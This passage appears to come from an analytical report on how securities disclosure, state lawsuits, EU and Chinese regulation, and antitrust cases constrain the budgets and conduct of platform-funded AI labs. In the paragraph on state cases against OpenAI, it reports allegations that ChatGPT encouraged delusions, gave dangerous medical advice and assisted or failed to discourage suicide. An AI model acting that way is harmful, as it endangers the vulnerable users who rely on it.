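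However, the platforms disclose far less about their labs than Anthropic does in its securities filing, which shows what it earns, how much of its revenue comes through cloud companies and how much computing it has promised to buy. Alphabet reports the cost of its general AI models only as part of "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $16.8 billion in 2025, and Meta gives no figure for its lab.

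The gap extends to what companies tell investors about safety. In an amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that, because of what it expected from future models, it had reached its own safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Alphabet and Meta publish safety reports on their models, but in their annual reports they mostly discuss AI risk in general terms, such as the possibility of lawsuits, new laws and damage to their reputations.

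Securities law requires companies to disclose what is material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. Accountants often start with a threshold of 5% of profit, although US regulators warn them not to rely on it alone. Alphabet made an operating profit of $129 billion in 2025, so 5% would be about $6.5 billion. A $2 billion loss from an AI failure would fall well below that. The same loss would have equalled more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue that year. Alphabet's investors can therefore learn less about the same kind of event than Anthropic's, even if both companies follow the rules.

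The public learns most about a lab from a stock market listing when the lab is the whole business. A lab can also be open without a listing. OpenAI, which is unlisted, scored higher than Google and Meta in both safety assessments that graded all three.

### Meta's penalties and the cases against OpenAI

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every US state that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young people. According to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), it will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and pay matching amounts. The states had sought around $200 billion in damages, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT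 WITH STATES* that Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the deal wasn't tough enough. Individuals and school districts are still suing.

New Mexico, which also stayed out of the settlement, won a bigger award over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. A jury found 43 million violations of state law. The maximum penalty was about $220 billion, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $580 per violation. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that unpaid amounts carry 15% annual interest. A year's delay would therefore cost Meta $3.75 billion if it lost its appeal.

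It is tempting to compare these sums with Meta's profits and conclude that it can simply afford them. But a company that cares only about money will avoid misconduct when

- chance of having to pay × size of the penalty > gain from the misconduct

The penalty needed to deter a practice depends on how much the practice earns and how likely the company is to have to pay, not on the company's total profit. If a practice earns $10 billion and the company has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the penalty has to exceed $40 billion, whether the company makes $5 billion a year or $100 billion. Large profits make penalties more effective in one respect, because the company can pay them, whereas Shavell pointed out that firms with few assets may not be able to.

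Nobody outside Meta knows how much it gained from the features in dispute. Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. The settlement costs Meta at most $1.8 billion a year. Only part of the advertising income came from the disputed features, so the payment could exceed what Meta gains from them in a year. But the states' claims also covered earlier years, and the penalty looks smaller when compared with the gains from those years as well.

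Delay weakens penalties too. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, more than eight years before the judge's order. A company that earns 8% a year can set aside 54 cents today to pay a dollar in eight years. The executives responsible may also have left by then.

The changes to Meta's products may therefore matter more than the money. Teenagers will need a parent's permission to turn off a two-hour daily limit, and Meta will block them from most of both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. These rules reduce what Meta can gain from keeping teenagers online, so they work even if Meta can easily afford the fine. But Meta doesn't list any changes to its AI chatbots, and neither case concerned a frontier model.

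The state cases against OpenAI do concern AI models. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state argues the company should have foreseen the attack.

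OpenAI would find a large penalty much harder to pay than Meta would. A $25 billion judgment would take about four fifths of the $32 billion in cash that OpenAI was on course to have at the end of 2026 without new investment. That gives OpenAI a stronger reason to avoid losing in court, but might also lead the states to settle for less, since a bankrupt company can't pay them or fix its products.

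### What governments can require

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. None of the Chinese platforms signed.

Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act also binds companies that didn't sign, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If regulators count the whole group's revenue, Alphabet could be fined up to $12.1 billion, based on its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic about $140 million. Google's advertising business would then raise the maximum fine for a mistake by its lab. The formula for deterrence suggests that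 a higher maximum is useful if Google also gains more from cutting corners.

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so Google and Meta avoided very little oversight by staying out.

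The Chinese government can act much faster than Western courts. In 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, more than Alibaba's AI segment lost in any of the four quarters for which figures are available. The same year it limited children to about three hours of online games a week and stopped approving new games for months, which hurt Tencent. State-backed funds have also bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary included the right to appoint one of its three directors.

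These powers give Beijing a strong hold over the labs and the profits that pay for them. But it has used them mainly to control information, competition and children's screen time, and it also wants Chinese AI companies to succeed. It may therefore choose not to stop a dangerous model even though it can, and Chinese citizens have few ways to find out or object.

### How a competition case could shrink a lab's budget

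Competition law can limit a platform-funded lab by reducing the profits that fund it, even in a case that isn't about AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and other companies to make Google their default search engine. Google paid $26.3 billion for such deals in 2021.

The US Justice Department wanted Mehta to ban the payments and make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused both requests in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But he banned exclusive contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Both sides appealed.

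A harsher ruling wouldn't necessarily have left Google with less money for its lab. Trial testimony showed that Google paid Apple 36% of the search revenue it earned through Apple's browser. Suppose such a deal brings in 100:

| Outcome | Revenue | Payment to the phone maker | Left for Google before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google pays to be the default | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Payments banned and a fifth of searches leave | 80 | 0 | 80 |
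| Payments banned and half of searches leave | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Rivals can bid, so the payment rises | 100 | 45 | 55 |

A ban would reduce Google's income only if Google lost more than 36% of these searches. If Mehta's actual ruling encourages rivals to bid for the default position, it could cost Google more than a ban would.

The case against Meta threatened its lab more directly. The Federal Trade Commission asked a court to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission hadn't proved Meta still had a monopoly, because people could easily switch to TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026.

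Suppose Meta's apps made a profit of 100 a year, half of it from Instagram, and the lab cost 20. Spinning off Instagram would raise the lab's cost from 20% of the apps' profit to 40%. Meta's shareholders might own shares in both companies, but Zuckerberg could no longer use Instagram's profit to train models. If Meta sold Instagram for cash instead, the lab might have more money for several years and less after that.

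A ruling against a platform can also reduce an independent lab's funds. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would harm both its business and competition in AI, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. Google has since promised Anthropic far more money.
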